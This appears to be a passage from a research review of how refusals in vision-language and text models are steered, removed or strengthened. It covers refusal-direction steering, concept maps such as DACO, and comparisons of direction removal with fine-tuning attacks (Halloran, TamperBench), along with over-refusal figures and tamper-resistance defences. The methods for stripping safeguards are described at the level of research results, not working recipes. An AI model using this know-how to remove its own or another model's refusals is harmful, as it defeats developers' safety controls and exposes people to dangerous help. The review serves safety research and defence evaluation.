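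Their defence uses this finding in three steps. The model first writes a description of the image, which the system adds to the question along with a safety instruction. The system then compares the beginning of the model's response with typical refusals and calculates a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. Finally, the model answers the original question with its activations shifted according to the score:

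x′ = x + r(p − x)

Here *p* is the average activation at the beginning of a refusal. The score sets how far the activation moves towards *p*, from almost no change near 0 to almost all the way near 1. Because the shift always points towards *p*, its direction depends on the starting activation, whereas MARS uses a single fixed direction.

Park and colleagues measured how often attacks produced a harmful response, not how often the model refused. Across five kinds of attack, the success rate against the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 fell from 40.1–59.3% to 2.6–14.3%, and its scores on general image tasks did not change. Three other VLMs also became much harder to attack, although each lost up to two points on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about images.

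Steering may account for only a small part of the drop in successful attacks. With the reworded question but not the other two steps, attacks succeeded 2.8% to 7.1% of the time on the three repeated tests, about as rarely as with the full method. Rewording alone lowered the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 28.6, and the full method restored it. Steering thus mainly helped the model keep answering ordinary questions. This fits the earlier finding that a defender, unlike someone removing refusals, has to be selective.

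All the defences described here compute their signal from examples of refused and accepted inputs. None of them needs the concept map that dictionary-based steering methods such as DACO require.

### Lowering refusals by steering the vision encoder

The clearest reported drop in a VLM's refusals of unsafe inputs comes from Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*. They steered inside the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with about 4 billion parameters, before the image reaches the language model. Their direction was the difference between the encoder's average activations for unsafe and safe images. Like D'Incà and colleagues, they enlarged the activations' existing component along this direction, but they also tried reversing it.

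| Steering in one part of the encoder | Unsafe inputs refused | Safe inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 32% |
| Moderate enlargement | 94% | 60% |
| Strongest enlargement | 6% | 8% |
| Moderate reversal | 82% | 30% |
| Strongest reversal | 96% | 88% |

Steering moved the refusal rate for unsafe inputs between 6% and 96%. The rate for safe inputs moved with it, between 8% and 88%. The safe images in this test included deliberately difficult ones, which helps explain why the unsteered model refused 32% of the safe images.

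Moderately enlarging the direction raised refusals, but enlarging it further almost eliminated them. The strongest reversal raised them again. If the direction simply represented refusal or danger, refusals should rise or fall steadily from the strongest reversal to the greatest enlargement. The extreme settings may instead have disturbed the encoder so much that the language model received a badly distorted version of the image.

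That possibility matters for judging misuse, because a model that can't recognize a weapon in a photograph has no reason to refuse but also can't give useful help with it. Karamat and colleagues counted refusals without assessing whether the remaining responses were accurate, detailed or harmful, so a refusal rate of 6% is not evidence that the model gave harmful assistance in the other 94% of cases. They also report no comparison with a random direction of the same strength, which would have helped to show whether the drop to 6% depended on the chosen direction.

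The researchers also did not measure the model's abilities under steering. They gave it 100 MMLU questions while scaling its activations, a separate intervention that makes all the numbers in a layer larger or smaller. Its accuracy stayed at 44%. MMLU questions are written, so even using them under steering would have revealed little about damage to the vision encoder.

Scaling down the language model's activations, without using a safety direction, lowered the refusal rate from 72% to 37% on unsafe inputs and from 26% to 8% on safe ones. Scaling them up raised both rates to 98%. Since crude interventions can change how often this model refuses, a change in the refusal rate alone is little evidence of the mechanism behind it.

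The unmodified model also refused unsafe inputs at different rates in the two experiments, 72% for scaling and 84% for steering, and the paper does not explain why. The difference is too small to account for a fall to 6%, but it makes changes of around ten points, such as the rise from 84% to 94%, hard to interpret.

None of the steering strengths removed the component exactly, so the experiment did not test direction removal as defined earlier. The closest test was the moderate reversal, which changed the component's sign but kept its size, and it barely changed how often the model refused. If the component's sign determined whether the model refused, the reversal should have had a large effect.

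Karamat and colleagues present the work as an analysis of a potential weakness. They did not show that an attacker could produce the same internal changes with an image or prompt. People who hold the weights can make those changes directly, but they still need the model to interpret the picture and give a useful answer.

### Separating inputs without controlling refusals

The same study found that a direction can distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones without giving much control over refusals. In another part of the encoder, the activations of safe and unsafe images overlapped little along the direction, but steering there left the refusal rate for unsafe inputs between 80% and 84% at every strength.

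A model's activations may contain information that later layers don't use to determine whether the model refuses, or that they also get from elsewhere. Moving the activations along the direction that represents this information then changes what an observer would read from them, but has little effect on the response.

Steering the whole image hardly changed how often the model refused unsafe inputs, but its refusal rate for safe inputs ranged from 20% to 66%. Karamat and colleagues describe this part of the encoder as comparatively insensitive to steering, which is accurate for unsafe inputs but less so for safe ones.

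They also examined InternVL2.5-4B, a VLM from a different family, and found that the separation between safe and unsafe inputs varied across its layers in a broadly similar way. They did not steer that model, so the evidence for control comes from Qwen3-VL-4B alone.

A direction labelled "weapon" or "unsafe" may be excellent for detecting such content but, like Lee and colleagues' averaged "cat" direction, nearly useless for changing the model's answer. Determining whether it changes the answer requires intervening on the direction and observing the responses.

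### Abstention on harmless questions

Two further studies report altering refusals, but the questions were harmless. The models declined because they were unsure or because the image didn't contain the answer. This kind of refusal is usually called abstention.

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three VLMs ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. The paper calls the instructed condition "safety-constrained", but the instruction concerns unsupported answers, not dangerous requests. Qwen3-VL never abstained without the instruction, but with it abstained on 28% to 56% of the questions, depending on the test, including some it had answered correctly without the instruction.

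To see whether the models were still using the image when they abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty replaced each image with a corrupted version. They measured how much this changed the score of the first token of the model's original response:

V = z(clean image) − z(corrupted image)

Here *z* is the score and *V* the influence of the image. The image still influenced the score when the models abstained, so the instruction had not blocked their access to the visual information. But this measure is limited because the first token of an abstention might be the "I" in "I cannot determine this", and its score may depend on the image even if the model hasn't worked out the answer.

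A more direct test was to suppress the direction that separated abstentions from answers and check the models' outputs. The results for Qwen3-VL varied across the three tests.

| Test | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images (VQA-v2) | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| Objects and their relations (GQA) | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |

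On the everyday images, most of the lost abstentions became correct answers, which is good evidence that the model could already extract the needed information from the images. The last test provides much weaker evidence. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is no better than guessing. The three figures after suppression add up to slightly more than 100%. The share of wrong answers grew elevenfold on this test, although Gupta and Chakraborty call the increases in wrong answers comparatively modest.

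Another model, Phi-3-Vision, did much better on the object test. Its abstentions fell from 36% to 10%, correct answers rose from 55% to 85%, and wrong answers fell from 9% to 5%. A model that abstains can therefore still have the visual information needed to answer correctly, although this is not true of every abstention.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three VLMs 900 questions about 176 images that did not contain the answers. They had a language model sort the responses by the reason for declining. A VLM might decline because the evidence is missing, because it considers the request unsafe, or without giving a clear reason.

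Adding a direction computed from the models' own answers and abstentions raised the total refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. Where the researchers tested them, a random direction and one computed from shuffled labels produced no clear increase. The models almost never gave safety as the reason for the new refusals. The steered models still responded to all 704 requests to describe an image, and their MMMU scores changed by less than half a point.

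Fine-tuning had a much greater effect. The unmodified models refused 13.9% to 34.7% of the unanswerable questions, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised this to 87.7% to 94.9%. But in one fine-tuned model, up to 30.8% of responses contained both refusal language and an attempt to answer. A search for stock refusal phrases would count many of these as refusals.

Suresh and colleagues only added the direction, and neither study tested harmful requests. Suppressing abstention makes a model answer when it is unsure, which is a problem for accuracy but may not affect its refusals of dangerous requests. Joad and colleagues found a common core across kinds of refusal in text models, which gives some reason to suspect that abstention and safety refusal overlap in VLMs too. Finding out would require a test that includes both.

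### What a direct test of permanent removal would require

None of these experiments permanently removes a refusal direction from a VLM and then measures the harmful help the model gives. *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* (2026) addresses the closely related question of where a single direction, computed as a difference between averages, can be used to control refusal in multimodal models derived from language models.

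A direct test would compare the same VLMs before and after a permanent change to their weights. It would need several model families and sizes, because MARS had very different effects on models of similar size. It would also need a version of each model altered along a random direction, so that researchers could tell whether refusals fell because of the refusal direction or because of general damage to the model.

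The requests would have to cover harm in the words, harm in the image, and harm that appears only when the two are combined. A model might stop refusing openly dangerous written requests but still refuse requests with dangerous pictures, or the reverse. InternVL 3.5's strong results on images and weak results on video show that success with one kind of input doesn't guarantee success with another.

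Evaluators would have to read the responses as well as count refusals. They would check whether the model identified what the image showed, whether its help was specific and correct, and whether the person could easily have found the same help elsewhere. For dangerous subjects, this requires experts and secure handling of the results. The test should also include repeated attempts and different system prompts, since Arditi and colleagues found that the altered Llama 2 models still refused many requests when given a system prompt.

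Experiments should pay particular attention to whether removing the refusal direction damages vision. In text models, removing it barely changes the activations of harmless requests. The visual offset that D'Incà and colleagues found suggests that this may not hold for images. If every image has a large refusal component, removing the direction also changes the activations of harmless images substantially. The model might then describe pictures less accurately, or it might not need the removed component. Text benchmarks such as MMLU can't distinguish these outcomes, so experiments would have to test the altered models on questions about images, including difficult ones.

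Experiments also need a fair baseline for the unmodified models, because many VLMs refuse little to begin with. When D'Incà and colleagues asked five unsteered models to caption unsafe images, the models refused between 0.2% and 22.9% of them. On the image-based jailbreak test, the same models refused 77% to 97% of the openly harmful requests, but only 17% to 65% when the researchers paired the images with a harmless-sounding request. Removing the direction would add the most risk for requests that the model still refuses after such rewording, so a test should compare the original and altered models on those requests.

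## What concept maps of vision-language models contain

The experiments described so far used one direction or a few. A concept map contains thousands, and most have nothing to do with refusal. *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DACO, the main example of a concept map made for safety, which was built for three open-weight VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

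### From a dictionary to directions

Luo and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They kept one name for each noun meaning and dropped duplicates, which left 15,661 concepts, ranging from "taco" and "museum" to "stability" and "aggressiveness".

They then looked for examples of each concept in a public collection of about three million captioned web images. CLIP, a model that measures how well texts and images match, gave every candidate two scores between 0 and 1, one for the caption and one for the image. The researchers combined the scores into a distance, where a smaller number means a better match:

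distance = √(−(ln s_image + ln s_caption))

Suppose the concept is "apple" and the candidate is a photograph of a laptop with the caption "my new Apple". It might score 0.9 for the caption and 0.1 for the image. A blurry picture of a fruit bowl might score 0.5 for both. Both examples average 0.5, but the laptop's distance is 1.55 and the fruit bowl's is 1.18, so the fruit bowl ranks higher. The formula ranks examples higher when the words and the picture both show the concept.

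The resulting collection has over 400,000 caption-image pairs. For each concept, Luo and colleagues ran the VLM on the pairs that matched it best and on an equal number that matched it poorly, then took the difference between the average activations, as researchers do to compute a refusal direction. A larger VLM then used each concept's name and examples to rate it as desirable and worth preserving, or undesirable and needing removal.

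Finally, Luo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, using the concept directions as starting values. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the better of two autoencoder types captured 89% to 90% of the variation in the activations with this start and 85% to 87% without it. Training changes the directions, so one that began as "apple" may end up representing something else. The researchers therefore named each learned direction after the nearest concept in their dictionary. They labelled it undesirable if it was close to the average of the most undesirable concepts, and desirable if it was close to the average of the most desirable ones. Directions near neither average received no label, and the method does not change them.

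### What a map tells its reader

Besides looking up a concept's direction, a reader can start from an activation and list the concepts in it. Luo and colleagues did this with several jailbreaks. For one request in the violence category of a test set, the most active directions included those nearest to "aggressiveness" and "criminal record".

A map also shows how a model arranges its concepts. In DACO, "taco", "omelet" and "iced coffee" lie close together, as do "office building" and "auditorium". In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found directions for whole categories in an image encoder. In one layer, 90 directions each matched a complete group of image classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Their experiments on LLaVA suggested that pictures and words for the same thing activate some of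 the same directions, though they call this evidence preliminary.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, make such groups an explicit part of the map. They train one sparse autoencoder on the activations of a VLM and a second on the directions learned by the first:

w ≈ b + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

Here *w* is a direction for a specific concept, such as "truck", and each *g* is a direction for a broader one, such as "vehicle". Because "truck" and "jeep" share the "vehicle" direction, a reader of the map can find them together without having to think of every relevant word. The researchers applied the method to Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA, and report that steering a whole group at once is an effective way to change the models' answers.

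### Safety results and their cost

DACO steers a model by removing the undesirable directions and adding the desirable ones:

x′ = x − (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) + γ(v₁ + v₂ + …)

Each *u* is an undesirable direction, and *a* is how much of that direction the activation contains. Each *v* is a desirable direction, and γ is a fixed strength. The subtraction therefore depends on the input, while the addition is the same for every input, harmful or not.

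Luo and colleagues tested this on MM-SafetyBench, which combines harmful requests with images, and JailbreakV-28K, a collection of multimodal jailbreaks. Two automated judges, RoBERTa-SafeEdit and Qwen3Guard, scored the responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The last row of the table gives MMMU scores, which show the loss in general ability.

| Test and judge | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA 1.6 | InternVL 3.5 |
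|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, RoBERTa | 0.442 → 0.990 | 0.715 → 0.961 | 0.472 → 0.981 |
| MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3Guard | 0.652 → 0.984 | 0.669 → 0.995 | 0.719 → 0.987 |
| JailbreakV-28K, RoBERTa | 0.564 → 0.903 | 0.303 → 0.885 | 0.730 → 0.975 |
| JailbreakV-28K, Qwen3Guard | 0.543 → 0.841 | 0.203 → 0.803 | 0.649 → 0.970 |
| MMMU | 0.546 → 0.521 | 0.346 → 0.331 | 0.663 → 0.620 |

Steering improved safety on every measure, but it lowered MMMU accuracy by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points and made Qwen2.5-VL about 15% slower. On a test of harmless requests that look alarming, the refusal rate rose from 9% to 11% with steering, compared with 22% for a written safety instruction.

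These scores measure how often answers are safe, not how often the model refuses, so they are not comparable with the figures for MARS. For example, one jailbreak was a request for help with a fake website for a well-known brand. The steered model's answer included an explanation that this was illegal and a list of honest alternatives, which counts as safe with or without a formal refusal.

The judges also disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Before steering, Qwen2.5-VL's answers to MM-SafetyBench's health questions scored 0.437 with one judge and 0.928 with the other. Some of the improvement in the first judge's scores therefore came from answers that the second had already rated safe. The judges agreed much more closely on illegal activity, where scores rose after steering from 0.343 to 0.998 with one judge and from 0.272 to 0.980 with the other.

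### How much the map contributes

A method that uses a concept map may perform well for reasons other than the map. Luo and colleagues compared DACO with an existing steering method that contrasts activations for different kinds of query and uses no concept dictionary. On Qwen2.5-VL, the existing method scored 0.931 and 0.909 on MM-SafetyBench, so most of the safety gain did not require DACO's 15,661 concepts. It reduced the model's ability more, however, with an MMMU score of 0.488 against DACO's 0.521. The comparison may also overstate the existing method's safety, because its directions came from a held-out part of the same benchmark.

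Starting the autoencoder from the dictionary also made a modest difference. With the better type of autoencoder, it raised the JailbreakV-28K score from 0.822 to 0.841 and the MMMU score from 0.505 to 0.521. A map built from text alone did worse than one built from captions and images, scoring 0.848 compared with 0.903 with the RoBERTa judge. The images therefore seem to matter, even though directions computed from text can influence how a VLM responds to images.

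In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested how much a concept map contributes to steering LLaVA 1.6 to decline questions that an image cannot answer. They used sparse autoencoders that another team had already published. To find the relevant directions, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with "unanswerable" among the options and looked for directions that were more active when it correctly abstained than when it correctly answered, or the reverse. They then strengthened a few of the abstention directions and weakened a few of the answering ones. For comparison, they also steered the model's activations without an autoencoder.

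| Condition | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Steering without a map | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Steering with a map | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

The harmonic mean is high only if both other figures are high. Steering with the map raised it by half a point over simpler steering. The map's lead was larger on a second benchmark, at 2.8 to 5.5 points depending on the type of question. That benchmark pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and counts a pair as correct only if the model handles both. However, on two of the three question types, telling the model to abstain when unsure worked better than steering with the map.

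Both studies suggest that the advantage of a map lies mainly in precision, which matters more to a defender than to someone removing refusals.

### When a label misleads

The labels that make a map readable can be wrong. In the violent jailbreak above, another highly active direction was nearest to "shooting script". Luo and colleagues count it as matching the intent of the request, but a shooting script is the version of a screenplay that a film crew works from. The direction might represent gunfire, or it might represent fiction, since many jailbreaks are written as stories, and the label alone is not enough to tell which.

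The dictionary can also introduce errors. Dropping duplicate names merges different meanings of a word, so "crane" gets one entry for both the bird and the machine. The autoencoders for Qwen2.5-VL had only 14,336 directions, so at least 1,325 of the 15,661 concepts could not have supplied a starting direction.

The safety labels are also limited because harm often depends on the request rather than the concept. One of DACO's jailbreak examples strongly activated "computer system". That concept is relevant to both hacking and fixing a printer, so a label that covers all its uses can't distinguish the two.

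Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that the labels are at least consistent. For 72.3% of the concepts in the top 1% for desirability, the nearest neighbour in the activation space was also in the top 1%, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Among the ten nearest neighbours, the share fell to 34.7%. Replacing the VLM that assigned the labels with one from another family barely changed the safety or MMMU scores. But two models can assign the same wrong label, and neither test compares the labels with expert judgement.

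Even a large map has gaps, so someone who searches it for a word and finds nothing can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 directions on an image encoder and used an automated tool to match the directions to words. The tool found directions for 96.3% of the concepts in a list of basic visual terms, but for only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. It found none for 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists related to the training images.

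A concept can also be spread over several directions. Hasanov and colleagues found one direction that separated abstentions from answers almost perfectly on the questions they had used to find it, but it did not transfer equally well to other kinds of unanswerable question. When a question did not fit the image, steering got 57.6% of the pairs right, ahead of every rival method. When the correct option was missing from the list, steering got 30.2%, well behind the 41.3% of a method that rejects low-probability answers. The researchers conclude that abstention has no single universal direction. A map with one entry for "unsure" would therefore give readers too much confidence that the entry covers every kind of abstention.

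### Directions that describe but do not control

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured whether activating a direction makes the model report the concept in that direction's label. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, activated one direction at a time, asked what the image showed, and compared the one-word answer with the label. They counted a direction as interpretable or steerable if it scored above average on that measure.

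| | Above-average control | Below-average control |
|---|---|---|
| Clear label | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Unclear label | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Just over half of the directions with clear labels had little control over the answer. A quarter of all directions changed the answer in ways that their labels did not explain. Someone who selects directions by name would overlook these, although some may be the most effective in the map. The exact shares depend on the researchers' cutoff, which they set at an average, an arbitrary choice.

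To remedy this, Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the least useful directions and trained new ones for concepts a user specifies in advance. This raised their interpretability measure by 32.1% and their control measure by 14.5% on average. A map can be more useful to its users when its maker knows more about what they want.

Removing a concept can also work better than adding one. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) built a VLM around an image encoder with sparse, interpretable units. Suppressing the units for an object removed it from the model's descriptions, but strengthening the units for a new object could corrupt the output, especially with large changes to many units.

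### Objects, dangerous content and refusal

These maps contain mostly harmless concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives examples in which LLaVA describes a panda that is not in the picture and works shipwrecks or rainbows into the titles it writes for scientific articles. The concepts in *SAE++* and in Kulkarni and colleagues' study are also mainly objects and visual properties. Such directions can make a model misdescribe an image, but there is no particular reason to expect them to change whether it refuses a request.

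DACO's undesirable directions are more relevant to safety, but they represent dangerous content rather than the act of refusing. A dictionary of nouns may well include "refusal", but a direction computed from pictures and captions that match this word may be unrelated to the model's own refusals. Removing a model's representation of violence could even make the model less safe if it then fails to recognize dangerous content. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this was not the main effect. When they only removed undesirable concepts, using the dictionary without an autoencoder, Qwen2.5-VL's score on MM-SafetyBench rose from 0.442 to 0.771 with the RoBERTa judge.

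The effect of strengthening a concept is harder to predict. Strengthening "violence" might make a model's answers more violent, or it might make the model more likely to detect the danger and refuse. Luo and colleagues did not test this. The labels show which concepts their makers wanted to suppress, but a reader would have to experiment to learn how each one affects refusals.

The abstention directions in *Dr. No* are closer to refusal because they track a decision the model makes, but Hasanov and colleagues treat abstention and safety refusal as distinct.

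In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba used a map to choose training data that would change how a model refuses. They looked for safety-related directions that the existing training examples seldom activated, wrote new requests to match them, and trained a text-only model of 8 billion parameters on suitable responses. The finished model runs without any steering. With 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 ordinary ones, the model handled 77.75% of test requests correctly, compared with 71.75% after training on 8,000 ordinary examples. The whole gain came from less over-refusal, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. The success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

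### Four things that a project can publish

A concept map has four parts, and a project can publish some without the others. The method is the procedure for building the map. The stimuli are the example images and texts. The directions are the vectors, including those inside a trained autoencoder. The labels identify what each direction represents and, in a map made for safety, whether it is desirable.

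The parts of a concept map differ in how widely people can reuse them. Directions are specific to one model, so those for Qwen2.5-VL have no meaning in LLaVA. The stimuli work with any VLM, so anyone with the stimuli, the method and a model's weights can compute new directions for that model. Labels are easy to replace if another model can assign them, as one could for DACO.

| Project | Method | Stimuli | Directions | Labels |
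|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACO (Luo and colleagues) | Published, code promised | Promised | Promised | Part of the described dataset |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Published | In-house training data | Released for seven models | Not listed in the release |
| *Dr. No* (Hasanov and colleagues) | Published, code promised | Built from existing datasets | Reused from earlier releases | Abstaining or answering |
| Concept bottleneck autoencoders (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Published with code | Existing image dataset | Promised | Names of visual concepts |

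DACO would be the most complete release for safety purposes, because Luo and colleagues promise the steering software, the concept dataset and the trained autoencoders. Their project page, *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026), describes every concept as annotated either undesirable or benign, which suggests that the labels would be released too. The text of an April 2026 copy of the page mentions no download. Kulkarni and colleagues also promise, in an appendix, to release their trained models, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues link to the code for *SAE++*.

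*Qwen-Scope* is the most extensive publication of directions so far. The Qwen team released autoencoders for every layer of seven models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family, which also handles images. Hasanov and colleagues used one of these releases to study abstention on text questions. Because the directions were already published, they only had to find the labels themselves. Their work shows that people can add new labels to published directions for purposes the original team did not choose.

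Luo and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse their controls to weaken a model's safeguards, and that the safety-related concepts may contain sensitive material. Hasanov and colleagues call their method dual-use because someone could invert it to make a model less cautious, or strengthen it until the model refuses indiscriminately, which a censor could use to suppress legitimate answers. They add that the effects may vary across languages and groups of people, and recommend audits and human oversight before anyone uses the method where mistakes have serious consequences.

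## How direction removal compares with fine-tuning attacks

Anyone with a model's weights can stop it from refusing requests, either by fine-tuning it or by removing a direction. Most of the evidence comparing the two methods comes from text-only models.

### What each route changes in the weights

A fine-tuning attack uses requests paired with the kind of answer that a safety-trained model would decline to give. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make these answers more likely, by reducing the loss

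L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

Here *x* is a request, *y* is its answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. Each example trains the model towards a particular answer, so the model can learn content and style as well as a tendency to answer.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. A cheaper variant called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and trains a small correction:

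W′ = W + BA

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold only 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

Like LoRA, permanent direction removal makes a small change to the weights, and LoRA could in principle learn the same change. Direction removal only stops the model from producing activations along the chosen direction, so that direction determines the whole change in advance. The change LoRA makes depends on whatever is in its training examples.

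### Data, computing power and skill

Neither method needs much data. Direction removal needs only harmful and harmless requests, because it works from the activations they produce. Fine-tuning also needs answers to the requests, but not many. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned text models on 51 harmful examples. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) used 300 to fine-tune five text models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Harmful requests to these five models succeeded 0.3% to 8.7% of the time before training, depending on the model, and 96% to 97% of the time afterwards.

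Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Dombrowski et al. and Goel et al. both found that models became less safe after training on harmless examples. A hospital or company that adapts an open model to its own work may therefore weaken the model's safeguards.

Direction removal requires less computing than fine-tuning because it involves no training. Dombrowski and colleagues published software that can apply either method to text models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight data-centre processors. For a 405-billion-parameter model, they wrote separate code to fine-tune a compressed version but could not remove the direction from it.

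The two methods also require different skills. In the same software, fine-tuning works on a new model without extra preparation, while direction removal requires the user to specify some of the model's internal structure. But fine-tuning with the wrong training settings can ruin a model, so a careful attacker has to try several settings and test the results. The published comparisons measure refusals and lost ability but include little information on how many hours each method takes.

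Fine-tuning attacks can work on some closed models, whereas direction removal currently requires the model's weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) cites earlier work that used such a service to cut the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-4o by up to 95.8%. Fine-tuning loses this advantage on open-weight models, because anyone can use either method.

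### Head-to-head results on text models

Halloran applied both direction removal and fine-tuning to three text models and to a reasoning version of each. The table shows the share of 323 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
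| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |

Direction removal produced a lower refusal rate than fine-tuning in three of the six models and a higher one in the other three. It mostly failed on the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which still refused 70.6% of the requests.

The side effects differed much more. On seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, the fine-tuned models lost an average of 13.4% of their original scores, while the models without the refusal direction lost 2.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning but was 80.3 after direction removal. When the models summarised long discussions, fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41.2 percentage points, and direction removal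 lowered it by 1.7.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was again an exception, losing 5.4% of its ability after direction removal and 2.8% after fine-tuning. The direction may have been badly chosen, which Wollschläger and colleagues found can do a lot of damage.

Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Llama 3 family. They asked the altered models harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the answers. The ratings typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points after fine-tuning, with smaller losses in larger models, but hardly changed after direction removal. Scores on multiple-choice questions changed little with either method, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown the damage from fine-tuning.

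Fine-tuning seems to be the cruder method in these studies, but the training data may explain some of the damage. Halloran used 5,000 examples, only 2% of them harmful. The rest were book passages for the model to continue, which is poor training for following instructions. This mixture suits an attacker who has to hide harmful examples from a company's checks. Someone with the weights does not face those checks, and can choose better data and discard any damaged version of the model.

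### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested what such an attacker could achieve against 21 open-weight text models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using nine attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and reported the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 50% had to keep at least 45%.

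The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and more specific and convincing answers score higher.

Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. For ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The table gives the average score for the six attacks that trained models on harmful examples. In jailbreak-tuning, the examples are worded as jailbreaks.

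| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, altered style | 0.76 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |

LoRA was almost as effective as full fine-tuning, so an attacker would gain little by paying for the full version. Both methods also raised harmfulness when the training data was harmless, but by less.

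The scores describe the models after an attack, not how much the attack changed them. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. The scores also assume a persistent attacker who can test many versions and keep the best.

The cap on lost ability makes the results more credible. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and looked only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model with such losses may be of little use even if it answers every dangerous request. With the cap in place, the fine-tuned models kept at least 90% of their score, so fine-tuning does not have to cause the heavy losses seen in Halloran's experiment. The cap applies only to MMLU-Pro, but models that lost 10% or more on that test usually lost as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following.

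Developers' safety training did not consistently affect how well models withstood tampering. After the attacks, Qwen3 models with the developer's later training were generally less harmful than those without it. Llama 3 models with such training were generally more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests, not because they refused less often.

Preliminary tests on two larger models suggest that size offers no protection. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter models from the same families scored 0.81 and 0.83, respectively.

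The ninth attack disturbed the models' activations as they processed the input, until they produced harmful text. Its effect was comparatively mild in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attack did not look for a refusal direction or delete one, so *TamperBench* provides no evidence that direction removal is weaker than fine-tuning. One of the 21 models had been trained to withstand direction removal, but none of the nine attacks tested that training.

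### Whether defences against fine-tuning work

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The unprotected model had a worst-case score of 0.88, and the CRL defence lowered it only to 0.87.

Another defence, TAR, cut the worst case by 0.12, the largest reduction. But before any attack, the model protected by TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the unprotected model scored 0.45. Of the roughly 27 points lost, about 8 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A model that answers most questions badly will also give worse answers to harmful requests, so part of TAR's apparent protection may be lost ability.

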